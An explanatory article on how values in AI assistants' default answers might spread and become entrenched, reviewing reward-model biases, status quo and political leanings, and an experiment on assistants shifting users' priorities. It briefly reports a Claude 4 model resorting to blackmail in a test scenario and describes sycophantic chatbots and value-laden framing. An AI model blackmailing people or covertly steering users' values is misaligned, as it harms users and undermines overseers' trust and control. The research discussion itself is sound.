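# Entrenchment of the Values in AI Assistants' Default Behaviour

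## Default behaviour and what it would mean for its values to become entrenched

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People ask them many questions that have no single right answer, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend, how strict to be with a teenager, or whether to leave a secure job. Any answer to such a question emphasizes some considerations over others. Value entrenchment is the possibility that these patterns of emphasis, repeated across a very large number of conversations and carried over from one model to the next, become something a society takes for granted and finds hard to change.

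Two groups of researchers work on this, and they use some of the same words differently. Scientists who study human-AI interaction measure how conversations with AI affect people. Longtermist philosophers, who hold that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter a great deal morally, ask whether the values of one period could become permanent.

### How a developer makes an assistant

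Every assistant runs on a large language model, a network of adjustable numbers that produces text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next piece well. The network learns grammar and facts this way, along with how people argue, what they praise, and what advice columnists tell readers who have had a job offer. A model that has only been pretrained has no consistent way of responding, and may continue a question with five more questions instead of answering it.

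Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then has it write many answers and reinforces the better ones. People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, which learns from a sample of human or AI preferences and scores the other answers. Each preference is a small value judgment. For example, a grader who prefers cautious answers to blunt ones pushes the assistant slightly towards caution.

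Some developers also publish a behavioural specification, a written statement of how the model should act. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for human readers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is written for Anthropic's model itself and describes its own role in training as crucial. Neither document reliably describes what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the gap: training lags behind the text, it sometimes teaches things nobody intended, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Pretraining may determine how a model behaves in situations that post-training does not cover. Anthropic researchers who investigated why a Claude 4 model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario attributed this mostly to gaps in its safety training, which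 left the model to fall back on what it had absorbed in pretraining. An assistant's answers may therefore express a value that nobody at the company wrote down or even noticed.

Synthetic data is training text that an AI model produced, whether the developer commissioned it or unknowingly collected it from the web. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a common form, in which a company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning from successful attempts, and adds it to the next model's training data. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get some of the teacher's ability at lower cost. The teacher can be the same company's larger model or a competitor's. It is an open question how much of the teacher's manner and priorities the student also picks up.

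### Defaults, and who meets them

Default behaviour is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given other instructions. OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" and contrasts them with a smaller set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override. Among these defaults, tone and style can shift with the context of a conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity are supposed to change only if someone explicitly asks. Similarly, a business that builds a product on Anthropic's Claude can adjust the defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits that business sets.

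Most people probably get the default behaviour on most value-laden questions. This is an inference from how the products work, not a measurement, but it is a fairly safe one. A user annoyed by chatty answers can easily see the problem and ask for shorter ones, but it is harder to see how much weight an answer gives each consideration. Hardly anyone asking for advice writes "give my relationship twice the weight of my salary", and a person who already knew the weights would have less need to ask. Businesses change defaults mostly for narrow reasons of their own. An airline may tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, but it has no reason to specify how the assistant should weigh ambition against family. A heavily customised product can therefore still use the default behaviour on value-laden questions.

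An assistant's default behaviour varies with what the user has revealed, so part of what looks like the model's own value may come from the user.

If an assistant puts careers first by default, that leaning reaches everyone who asks, whereas a well-meaning friend with the same leaning affects only a handful of people. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, since its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". They also warn that nudging people towards Claude's own views could have an outsized effect on society, and name a "homogenization of views" as an outcome to avoid.

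### The job offer

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with the case of someone who has been offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner wants to stay. The person asks an AI assistant what to consider. The assistant sets out considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to the person, without making a recommendation.

Now suppose that the answer has four paragraphs on salary, seniority and later opportunities, and one on the relationship. Every sentence may be true. There is no claim to dispute and no advice to reject, yet the person has spent most of the exchange thinking about their career. (The leaning could as easily run the other way. The example fixes a direction only so that there is something definite to follow.)

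Anthropic doubts that an assistant can be neutral. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) uses almost the same case, whether to take a new job, and says that Claude's response "inevitably reflects certain values". That seems right, since even giving both sides equal space treats a pay rise and a shared life as similarly important. Defaults can differ in how they weigh the two and in how consistently they do so. A single answer that favours career is noise, but if the same leaning appears across a thousand users and many phrasings, it is an embedded value, whether or not anyone chose it.

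The answer might change the asker's value priorities, meaning the relative weight they give to competing values when they make a judgment. Rahman and colleagues distinguish these from attitudes, which concern a particular object, such as this job. Values apply across situations, so giving more weight to personal advancement could also affect a later decision about caring for a parent. They also distinguish a person's overall ordering of values, which usually changes slowly, over years, from the priorities active in a single judgment, which shift readily with context. A conversation can therefore sway the decision about the job without much changing the person's overall ordering of values.

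### Influence, homogenisation, entrenchment, lock-in

Discussions of AI and values often slide between four different things.

The simplest case is influence on one person. The person asking comes away giving career more weight than they otherwise would have. The effect might last for years or only a few hours.

Homogenisation is a fall in variety across people or across models. Influence can move everyone in the same direction without reducing variety, just as a scattered crowd stays equally scattered if each person takes one step east. Rahman and colleagues found that people who talked through a dilemma with an assistant shifted in a common direction for a short time, without any detectable convergence in their values or their advice.

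Entrenchment is a gradual process in which a value becomes both more widespread and harder to change. If advice to put career first spread everywhere but vanished with the next model update, it would be a fashion rather than an entrenched value. It would be entrenched if employers had come to count on people relocating, if couples who stayed put had to explain themselves, and if a developer that rebalanced its assistant's answers faced complaints that the assistant had become sentimental. This can happen even if people remain different in other respects.

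Lock-in is the extreme case, in which the value stays dominant and its dominance cannot in practice be reversed. Usage of this term varies the most.

### Two meanings of lock-in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs has reached "a dominant and persistent position", while the alternatives shrink to the margins or disappear. They worry about a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They say a population could settle on a false belief about a matter of fact, as people once did with the idea that the sun circles the earth, or on a harmful belief about a question that has no factual answer. Their examples of the second kind are slavery and racism.

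The researchers use loss of diversity, or homogenisation, as their observable measure of lock-in. Homogenisation is a plausible symptom of lock-in, but variety can fall and later recover. Their loop also mainly amplifies what users already believe, whereas a default can introduce a priority that few of its users held and that came from a grader's taste or a line in a specification.

The longtermist usage is older and concerns far longer spans of time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot and then sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies the claim behind this comparison, that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Others have tried to define lock-in precisely. Stafforini and Vandermerwe, quoted in *What is lock-in*, consider a property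 of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel associates the term with a single world-governing AI whose values never change.

MacAskill has since come to find the term "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that it suggests a state nobody can leave, whereas some of the central cases involve powerful people who could change course but never will. Defining lock-in by persistence is also difficult, because a society might be stuck in a cycle of boom and bust and so keep changing. The best definition he knows, from Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, is based on uncertainty and says that a feature locks in when a wide range of possible long-run outcomes becomes much narrower. MacAskill himself prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence, which applies to an effect that could easily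 not have happened, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be.

By that standard, a leaning in career advice is a very small matter, and calling it "lock-in" would exaggerate its importance. The mechanisms also differ. In MacAskill's main examples, someone entrenches values deliberately, as when a dominant state builds an AI to enforce its constitution or a ruler who no longer ages stays in power. Defaults can entrench values without anyone wanting them to. This is closer to the second of two processes that the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, in which decentralised competition makes some values more common than others.

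Hanson also objects to both versions that being able to last does not mean something will stay the same. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values still change, and software rots even though it can be copied forever.

One part of the longtermist argument does apply to AI assistants. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for only ten years but uses that time to secure twenty more, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and allows that it could begin with something as modest as a worldwide commitment to minimal moral norms. Similarly, a value in an assistant's default behaviour is becoming entrenched, rather than merely popular, only if each round of use and retraining makes the next change harder than the last.

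### The argument as a chain

The case for entrenchment consists of six claims. Each needs its own kind of evidence, but people often cite evidence for one as though it supported the rest.

- Defaults carry particular values. To show this, researchers would put the job question to an assistant many times, in different wordings and languages and with no other instructions, and find a stable leaning. If the leaning flips when the wording changes, there is no embedded value to spread.
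- Users take those values up. This needs experiments that assign people at random to consult an assistant or not, and measure their priorities before, just after and some time later. Choices are better evidence than questionnaires, and a shift that fades within the hour is weak evidence.
- Uptake adds up to a social norm. A norm is more than many people with the same preference, because people expect it of one another and disapprove of exceptions. Good evidence would be a change that follows the spread of assistants, is larger where use is heavier, and reaches people who do not use them. A weak job market could also make everyone more career-minded, so timing alone proves little.
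- Other developers' models come to share the values. Similar answers from rival assistants are only a start, since all of them learned from much the same web. The claim needs a route from one model to another, such as distillation or deliberate imitation.
- Successor models inherit them. Here the clean test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with text from a predecessor that has the leaning and one without, and compare their answers.
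- The result resists correction. Persistence is not enough, because a default that nobody has tried to change looks just like one that nobody can. The telling cases are those in which a developer, a regulator or the public tried to shift a default and failed, or paid heavily to succeed.

If each of the six claims were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about one in four. But the claims are not independent, and not every version of the worry requires all six. Models could come to share a leaning and pass it on to later models without influencing users, which would entrench the value in the models but not in society. A single dominant assistant could also shift a norm even if no rival copied it.

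### Why it matters which value it is

The same process could entrench a good norm or a bad one. Forethought's example of a good norm is that assistants show no loyalty to a politician, a company or their own maker. The whole benefit of entrenching this norm is that it becomes harder to change. If the public has come to expect it, a government that demanded a partisan model would be breaking a visible standard, and people could protest or switch providers.

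When an entrenched default is wrong, the difficulty of changing it prolongs the harm. Entrenchment can also make the error harder to discover, because fewer people are left who disagree. Factual errors can be checked against outside evidence. Qiu and colleagues list human fact-checking among the forces that could pull a society back from lock-in, along with AI abilities that do not derive from human opinion. Neither helps much with the job offer, because the answer contains no factual error and career should come first for some couples. The problem with an entrenched career-first default would be that a weighting that suits some people had become the standard for everyone, though hardly anyone had decided it should.

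People are poor judges of which norms are good enough to entrench and which should stay open to change. Those who defended slavery did not think it was an error. Askell and colleagues expect parts of their own document to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong" in retrospect, and Forethought can name only a few traits, including honesty and impartiality, that seem likely to stay good as models become more capable. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill argues that if some values must be locked in, they should be open-minded and exploratory ones, but that it would be better still to remove the risk altogether. He concedes that keeping the future open may, paradoxically, require locking in certain institutions, with free speech an obvious candidate. Hanson distrusts this remedy because any authority strong enough to restrain competition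 between values could freeze those values itself. He also suspects that many who favour such an authority mainly want to protect the values they have now.

For an assistant, the counterpart of MacAskill's open-minded values would be a default of setting out the considerations and leaving people to decide. This is probably the least risky kind of default to entrench. The answer about the job offer follows this default, but it gives four paragraphs to the career and one to the partner.

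## How values enter default answers and which ones have been measured

An answer that gives four paragraphs to the career and one to the partner could get that emphasis from any of five sources: the text the model first learned from, the people who graded its answers, the reward model that generalised from those grades, the behavioural specification, or the instructions a company places at the top of each conversation. Different people control each source, and quite possibly none of them had an opinion about careers.

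### Pretraining text and raters

The developer's engineers choose which collections of text to use and what to filter out, but there is too much text for them to choose its values sentence by sentence. The mix of values therefore depends mainly on who writes online and in which languages. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews several older studies in which models' default answers were closest to the moral and cultural norms of the United States and Protestant Europe, and attributes this partly to uneven participation in the internet. The text a model learns from about decisions like the job offer could be skewed in a similar way, without anyone intending it, if people who moved for work write about it more than people who stayed.

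The developer also decides whom to hire as raters, what guidance to give them, and which answers they compare. A smaller developer may instead download a public preference dataset, which reflects the tastes of raters it did not choose.

Raters can reward qualities they weren't asked to reward. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50 per cent more than human judges did, and users trusted those chatbots more. If raters also favour agreeable answers, asking them to pick the more helpful answer partly trains the model to agree with people.

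### The reward model

Developers usually make a reward model by retraining an existing language model, called the base model, to output a score instead of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the base model's leanings survive that retraining. They compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma, both families of downloadable models.

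The researchers had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. To interpret the scores, they used a list that psychologists had already sorted into agency words, which concern achieving individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

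The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores track something like value and not just how common a word is. The difference was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about four-tenths of a standard deviation between the averages). One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, and the one built on Llama gave its top score to "Freedom" while the one built on Gemma gave its top score to "Love".

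Communion words, which concern relationships, outnumbered agency words in both model families, but by different margins. Among the ten highest-scoring words for the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were communion words and 2.33 were agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were five and zero.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split further upstream. They found it in the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, and also in the versions that had only been through pretraining. The standard mathematics of post-training shows why this matters:

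π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, β sets how much the score counts, and Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer becomes likely if the starting model already gave it a high probability or if the reward model scores it highly. When the reward model also started as a pretrained model, pretraining affects both π_base and r.

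For any two models, the equation can also be solved for the reward that would turn one into the other, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Christian and colleagues calculated this reward for Gemma and Llama models, giving more weight to words that at least one of the two was likely to use. The reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and second lowest for "Love", above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

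To test whether more preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 preferences between pairs of answers, and subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, which contains about 850,000. With Skywork, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The choice of dataset mattered little, but more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to offset it.

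That remedy did not work for every model. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 preferences did not close their gap with either of the other two families. A Llama and Gemma pair trained by Yang and colleagues still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences. However, their method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too. Even if the gap closed, the reward models would not be neutral, because they would have converged on whatever the preference data favours.

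The training experiments used small models, the questions called for one-word answers, and the scores came from reward models rather than finished assistants. It is uncertain how much these results apply to an assistant's answer about a job offer. Still, the contrast between agency and communion is close to the one between the career and the relationship, and an engineer who picks a base model for its accuracy may unknowingly change how the assistant weighs the two.

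### The specification and the system prompt

People set out values most deliberately in the behavioural specification. Anthropic credits its constitution to five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell and colleagues call it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aim to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it, although some specialised models do not fully fit it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* quotes critics who object that it is unclear what Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on or how they rank against one another. The critics also ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to someone comparing it with competitors.

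OpenAI's wording on neutrality is about the individual user. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI says it wants its models to help people make their own decisions, which includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" as rules that a user could override. Anthropic puts more weight on the effect across society and warns about a "homogenization of views".

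Neither company's wording specifies how long the paragraph about the partner should be. An assistant can have no agenda, mention every consideration and still devote most of its answer to one of them.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, puts ahead of the user's first message. A few employees can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and most users never see it. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes one that xAI wrote for its assistant Grok. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, the prompt allows Grok to ignore the user's restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec also let outside businesses override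 the defaults of objectivity and neutrality, provided they did not set out to deceive anyone.

These instructions may lose their effect in a long conversation, and the model could then move back towards the defaults it learned in training. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that models drift noticeably from their instructions and persona within about eight turns.

### Growth over connection in everyday dilemmas

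*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the job offer. It uses 5,728 dilemmas that people had posted to four Reddit advice forums, including 3,095 from a women-focused forum and 1,760 from one about careers. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, named the main value behind each option in a few words. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92 per cent. The research team then grouped the 2,288 distinct values into four categories: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection.

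Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then had to pick one option in each dilemma without explaining why. For every pair of values, the researchers counted how often each model's choices favoured one over the other. They then averaged each value's results against the other three, so a score of 0.5 means the model favoured that value as often as it favoured the others.

Connection came last for all three models, significantly below each of the other values. Growth beat connection in every forum, though for DeepSeek the difference in the men's forum could easily have been chance (p = 0.10). Security won more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum, and growth won less often.

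The scores are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues compare the models' choices with an even split, not with what thoughtful people would choose. People who write to strangers about a friendship are often describing a bad one, so a model that chooses leaving it does not necessarily undervalue friendship in general. The researchers acknowledge that one option can express several values. GPT-4o also labelled the dilemmas that it then had to decide, which is somewhat circular.

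### Favouring what already exists

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested 11 AI models for status quo bias, the tendency to demand more evidence for a change than for carrying on as before. They wrote more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy and put each to at least six of the models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts (University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change*, 2026).

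The policy questions were the controlled part. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

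The researchers built 24 scenarios like this and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent. They wrote each version twice, once with the plan as new and once with it already in place. Six models answered all 4,800 prompts, which gave 28,800 answers. The models backed the plan about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent of the time when it was new. Differences between the models explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

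The researchers also express the result as odds, which were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, turns this into "7.5 times more likely", but the chance of a favourable answer only about doubled. (Odds divide the chance of a yes by the chance of a no. The two percentages on their own give a ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios.)

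The evidence was weaker outside policy. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative, and the old car is a reasonable clue to what the user likes. There was no strong sign of the bias in recipes, 40 per cent of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where 21 per cent of the suggestions were heat pumps.

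Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because the policy has survived some scrutiny, people have adapted to it, and repealing it has drawbacks. Wynes thinks the same caution might serve people well in areas such as proven medical advice. But a gap of 36 percentage points seems hard to justify this way when the only change was which option was already in place.

The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a separate, earlier study in which four chatbots favoured incremental environmental measures. A default preference for incremental change matters for entrenchment regardless of a model's other values, because it protects existing norms, whatever they are.

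### Political leanings

Khetan and Khetan tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unionising at work and free healthcare. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI models scored the responses from −100 (entirely right-leaning) to +100 (entirely left-leaning). Seven of the eight models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero was not significant.

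The judges were not centred on zero either. They gave a deliberately balanced response a score of +15.5. Subtracting that leaves the seven models between about 9 and 23, still left of centre but much closer to it, though a correction based on a single response is rough. Human judges also found a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models, according to a survey of more than 10,000 Americans by Westwood and colleagues, cited by Khetan and Khetan. However, an average can hide differences between issues. Ghosh and colleagues note that the same model may take a more right-wing position on immigration and a more left-wing one on reproductive rights.

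People seldom ask an assistant to take a side. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. If Claude influences its users' politics, it probably does so mostly through how it explains issues.

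*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) introduces a test for this kind of influence. A model receives matching requests about political counterparts, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. An AI judge then checks whether the two answers use the same tone, caveats and standards of proof, and scores each one separately for helpfulness. Asked to criticise Christianity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms. Asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique that separated doctrines from believers. Either answer might seem acceptable on its own, and the uneven treatment shows only when someone compares them. The influence in the job offer answer is also hard to detect from that answer alone, since every sentence in it may be true.

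GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 per cent on evenness and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 per cent. Among the leading models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest at 47.4 per cent and Grok 4.3 lowest at 25.2 per cent, so a default can differ a good deal between versions from one company. A low score shows that a model is uneven but not which side it favours. The test also assumes that both halves of a pair deserve matching treatment, which some people would dispute for some pairs.

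Phan and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to be more even and more helpful, using about 500 prompts for each goal. Its evenness rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. Christian and colleagues needed around 100,000 general-purpose preferences to offset a difference between two base models. The experiments are too different to compare strictly, but they suggest that a leaning which ordinary training leaves in place may shift quickly once developers measure it and train against it.

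### Rewording, translation and realistic use

Many older studies gave models opinion surveys or multiple-choice questions, and researchers disagree about whether the answers reflect anything stable. Christian and colleagues cite a paper on this question by Khan and colleagues, titled "Randomness, not representation".

Wording alone can produce something that looks like a value. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do. The models' answers also depended on whether a choice was worded as a "yes" or a "no", an effect the researchers did not find in people. In the turbine example, a chatbot that simply tended to answer "no" would reject both the new pause and its repeal. The Waterloo researchers phrased their policy questions in two ways, which helps with this problem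 if a "no" means something different in each.

The difference between Llama and Gemma held up well, appearing across 54 versions of the question. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options in the Reddit dilemmas, about 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same, though reordering is a milder test than rewriting. The political role-play results were less stable. Khetan and Khetan found that scores varied more between paraphrases of the same scenario in the later stages. Models also took firmer positions in those stages than when asked directly, so pressing a model to commit seems to make the result depend more on how the tester wrote the scenario.

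Answers also change with the person asking. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a benchmark of environmental attitudes in 31 models, found that responses shifted with the persona in the prompt and moved towards the user's stated ideology. Questionnaire results can therefore reflect the user's politics as well as the model's default.

Dhingra cites studies in which the same question got culturally different answers in different languages. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Findings from English-language advice forums may therefore be a poor guide to the answers a user in Jakarta or São Paulo gets.

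Requiring tests to resemble realistic use rules out more of the evidence. A role-play does not show default behaviour, because it instructs the model to act as someone with loyalties and a deadline. Khetan and Khetan also accessed their models through OpenRouter, a service for programmers, so their results may not reflect any system prompts that consumer apps add. One-word answers are a poor guide to the advice a model gives. Gemma-based reward models gave their highest scores to words like "love", but Gemini, which Google builds with related technology, ranked connection last when it had to choose between options. This comparison is imperfect because the models and tests were different.

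The dilemmas that Chen and colleagues used are the closest to what people actually ask, and the Waterloo policy questions best isolate a single cause. Their results suggest opposite answers to the job offer question. The models favoured growth in the Reddit dilemmas, which would mean moving to the new city, but favoured the status quo in the policy questions, which would mean staying. Neither experiment shows which preference would be stronger here, or how much space the assistant would give each option if it left the choice to the person asking.

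## Whether using an assistant changes what a person values

Someone who reads four paragraphs about the career and one about the partner might notice the imbalance and correct for it, or might skim the answer and forget it. An assistant's leaning can affect society through its users only if it has a lasting effect on them. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen.

### From the answer to the reader

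An assistant's answer brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out. Psychologists have found that an idea people have just encountered affects how they interpret what comes next, and that this effect fades with time. Rahman and colleagues use that research to explain why a conversation might change a person's priorities only briefly. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, draws a parallel with news organisations, whose choice of stories affects which issues the public considers important.

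An assistant can also frame the same consideration in different ways, such as describing leaving a city as "a fresh start" or as "giving up what you have built". Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested chatbots that seemed neutral but framed US budget questions in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism. They also describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which partisan chatbots changed how people divided a budget, sometimes against the person's own party. Those chatbots differed mainly in framing, with one stressing security and another fairness. Users who recognised the bias were influenced almost as much as those who didn't.

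A third route is through the user's own writing. *Reactive Writers* reports that people who adapt an AI suggestion put its framing into their own tone and mix it with their own experiences, though its evidence is not strictly causal. The borrowed idea may then be hard to tell from an original one.

People also infer what they think from what they have said. Someone who has just written to their partner that the promotion is a chance that won't come again may conclude that they care a lot about it. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, quotes Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University on two rival explanations. People may adjust their stated attitude to avoid contradicting what they wrote, or writing one side of an argument may make that side easier to remember.

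Any of these routes could change a person's opinion on one issue without changing their value priorities. For example, someone who learns that the new job allows remote work may decide to take it while caring about the relationship as much as before. Most experiments measure opinions, which are easier to ask about, so their results don't directly show whether an assistant changes what people value.

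### Two hundred people and a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues measured priorities directly in a preregistered experiment (they recorded their questions and planned analysis in advance). 200 US adults each completed three rounds in about half an hour. In each round, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and filled in a values questionnaire.

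One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who paid half his family's rent and provided most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease on a place two hours away. All three dilemmas set personal interests against obligations to others, and participants saw them in different orders.

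Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 people discussed their dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each) for up to ten minutes, while a control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text about theirs. The researchers told all three assistants to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend an action or advocate any values. Every conversation opened with the same question about the main things to weigh.

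The questionnaire, a standard one called the PVQ-RR, describes people with various goals and asks how similar the respondent is to each, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Rahman and colleagues split its 57 items into three sets of 19, so that nobody saw an item twice. Average scores differed between the sets by up to 0.37 points, so the researchers rotated their order and adjusted for the differences. They also subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

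personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (success and influence), CO is conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each multiplier is the number of items used to calculate that score. A result of zero means the person gives personal and social values equal weight.

All four groups started with a slight social focus. After the conversations, the three AI groups had shifted to a personal focus. Relative to the control group's change, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects are small to medium (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37), in the same range as those of exercises psychologists design to change people's values. Most of the shift was in self-enhancement. Participants did not report caring much less about other people,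 so someone weighing the job offer might become more ambitious but still care about their partner about as much as before.

By the end of the third round, which took most people about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero.

The fading is a little less clear than those figures suggest. Between the second and third rounds, the AI groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the control group. Perhaps working through several dilemmas gradually makes everyone more focused on personal interests, and the conversation only speeds this up. The groups were also small, so the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two assistants only if it was about 0.37 points or more, and a comparison with the control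 group cannot have been much more sensitive. They could easily have missed a remaining effect half the size of the original.

The third round also introduced a new dilemma, so the shift may have faded because the subject changed rather than because time passed. Someone deciding about a real job might reread the conversation the next evening, which could revive the same priorities.

The participants shifted in a common direction but did not detectably become more alike in which values they ranked highest, though the test could have missed a moderate convergence. By the third round, people in the AI groups did differ less in how sharply they ranked some values above others. Their written advice did not converge either, even though they borrowed words from the assistants. On average, a person's advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with their own assistant's messages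 than with messages from someone else's conversation with the same assistant about the same dilemma. This borrowing was specific to each conversation, which may be why it did not make the advice more uniform. People who borrowed more did not shift more, so the experiment does not support the idea that people pick up an assistant's values through its wording.

### What the control group can and cannot show

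The control group read a text of about 350 words that combined answers from the same three models. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma and added no new ones. It appeared in the same interface, under the same "Thinking partner" label. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading a short AI-written summary.

The figures of 0.31 to 0.43 do not measure the total effect of using AI. If reading the summary also made people focus more on personal interests, the figures understate that effect. The control group's priorities drifted slightly, but every participant saw AI-written text in the second round, so there is no way to tell whether the text caused the drift.

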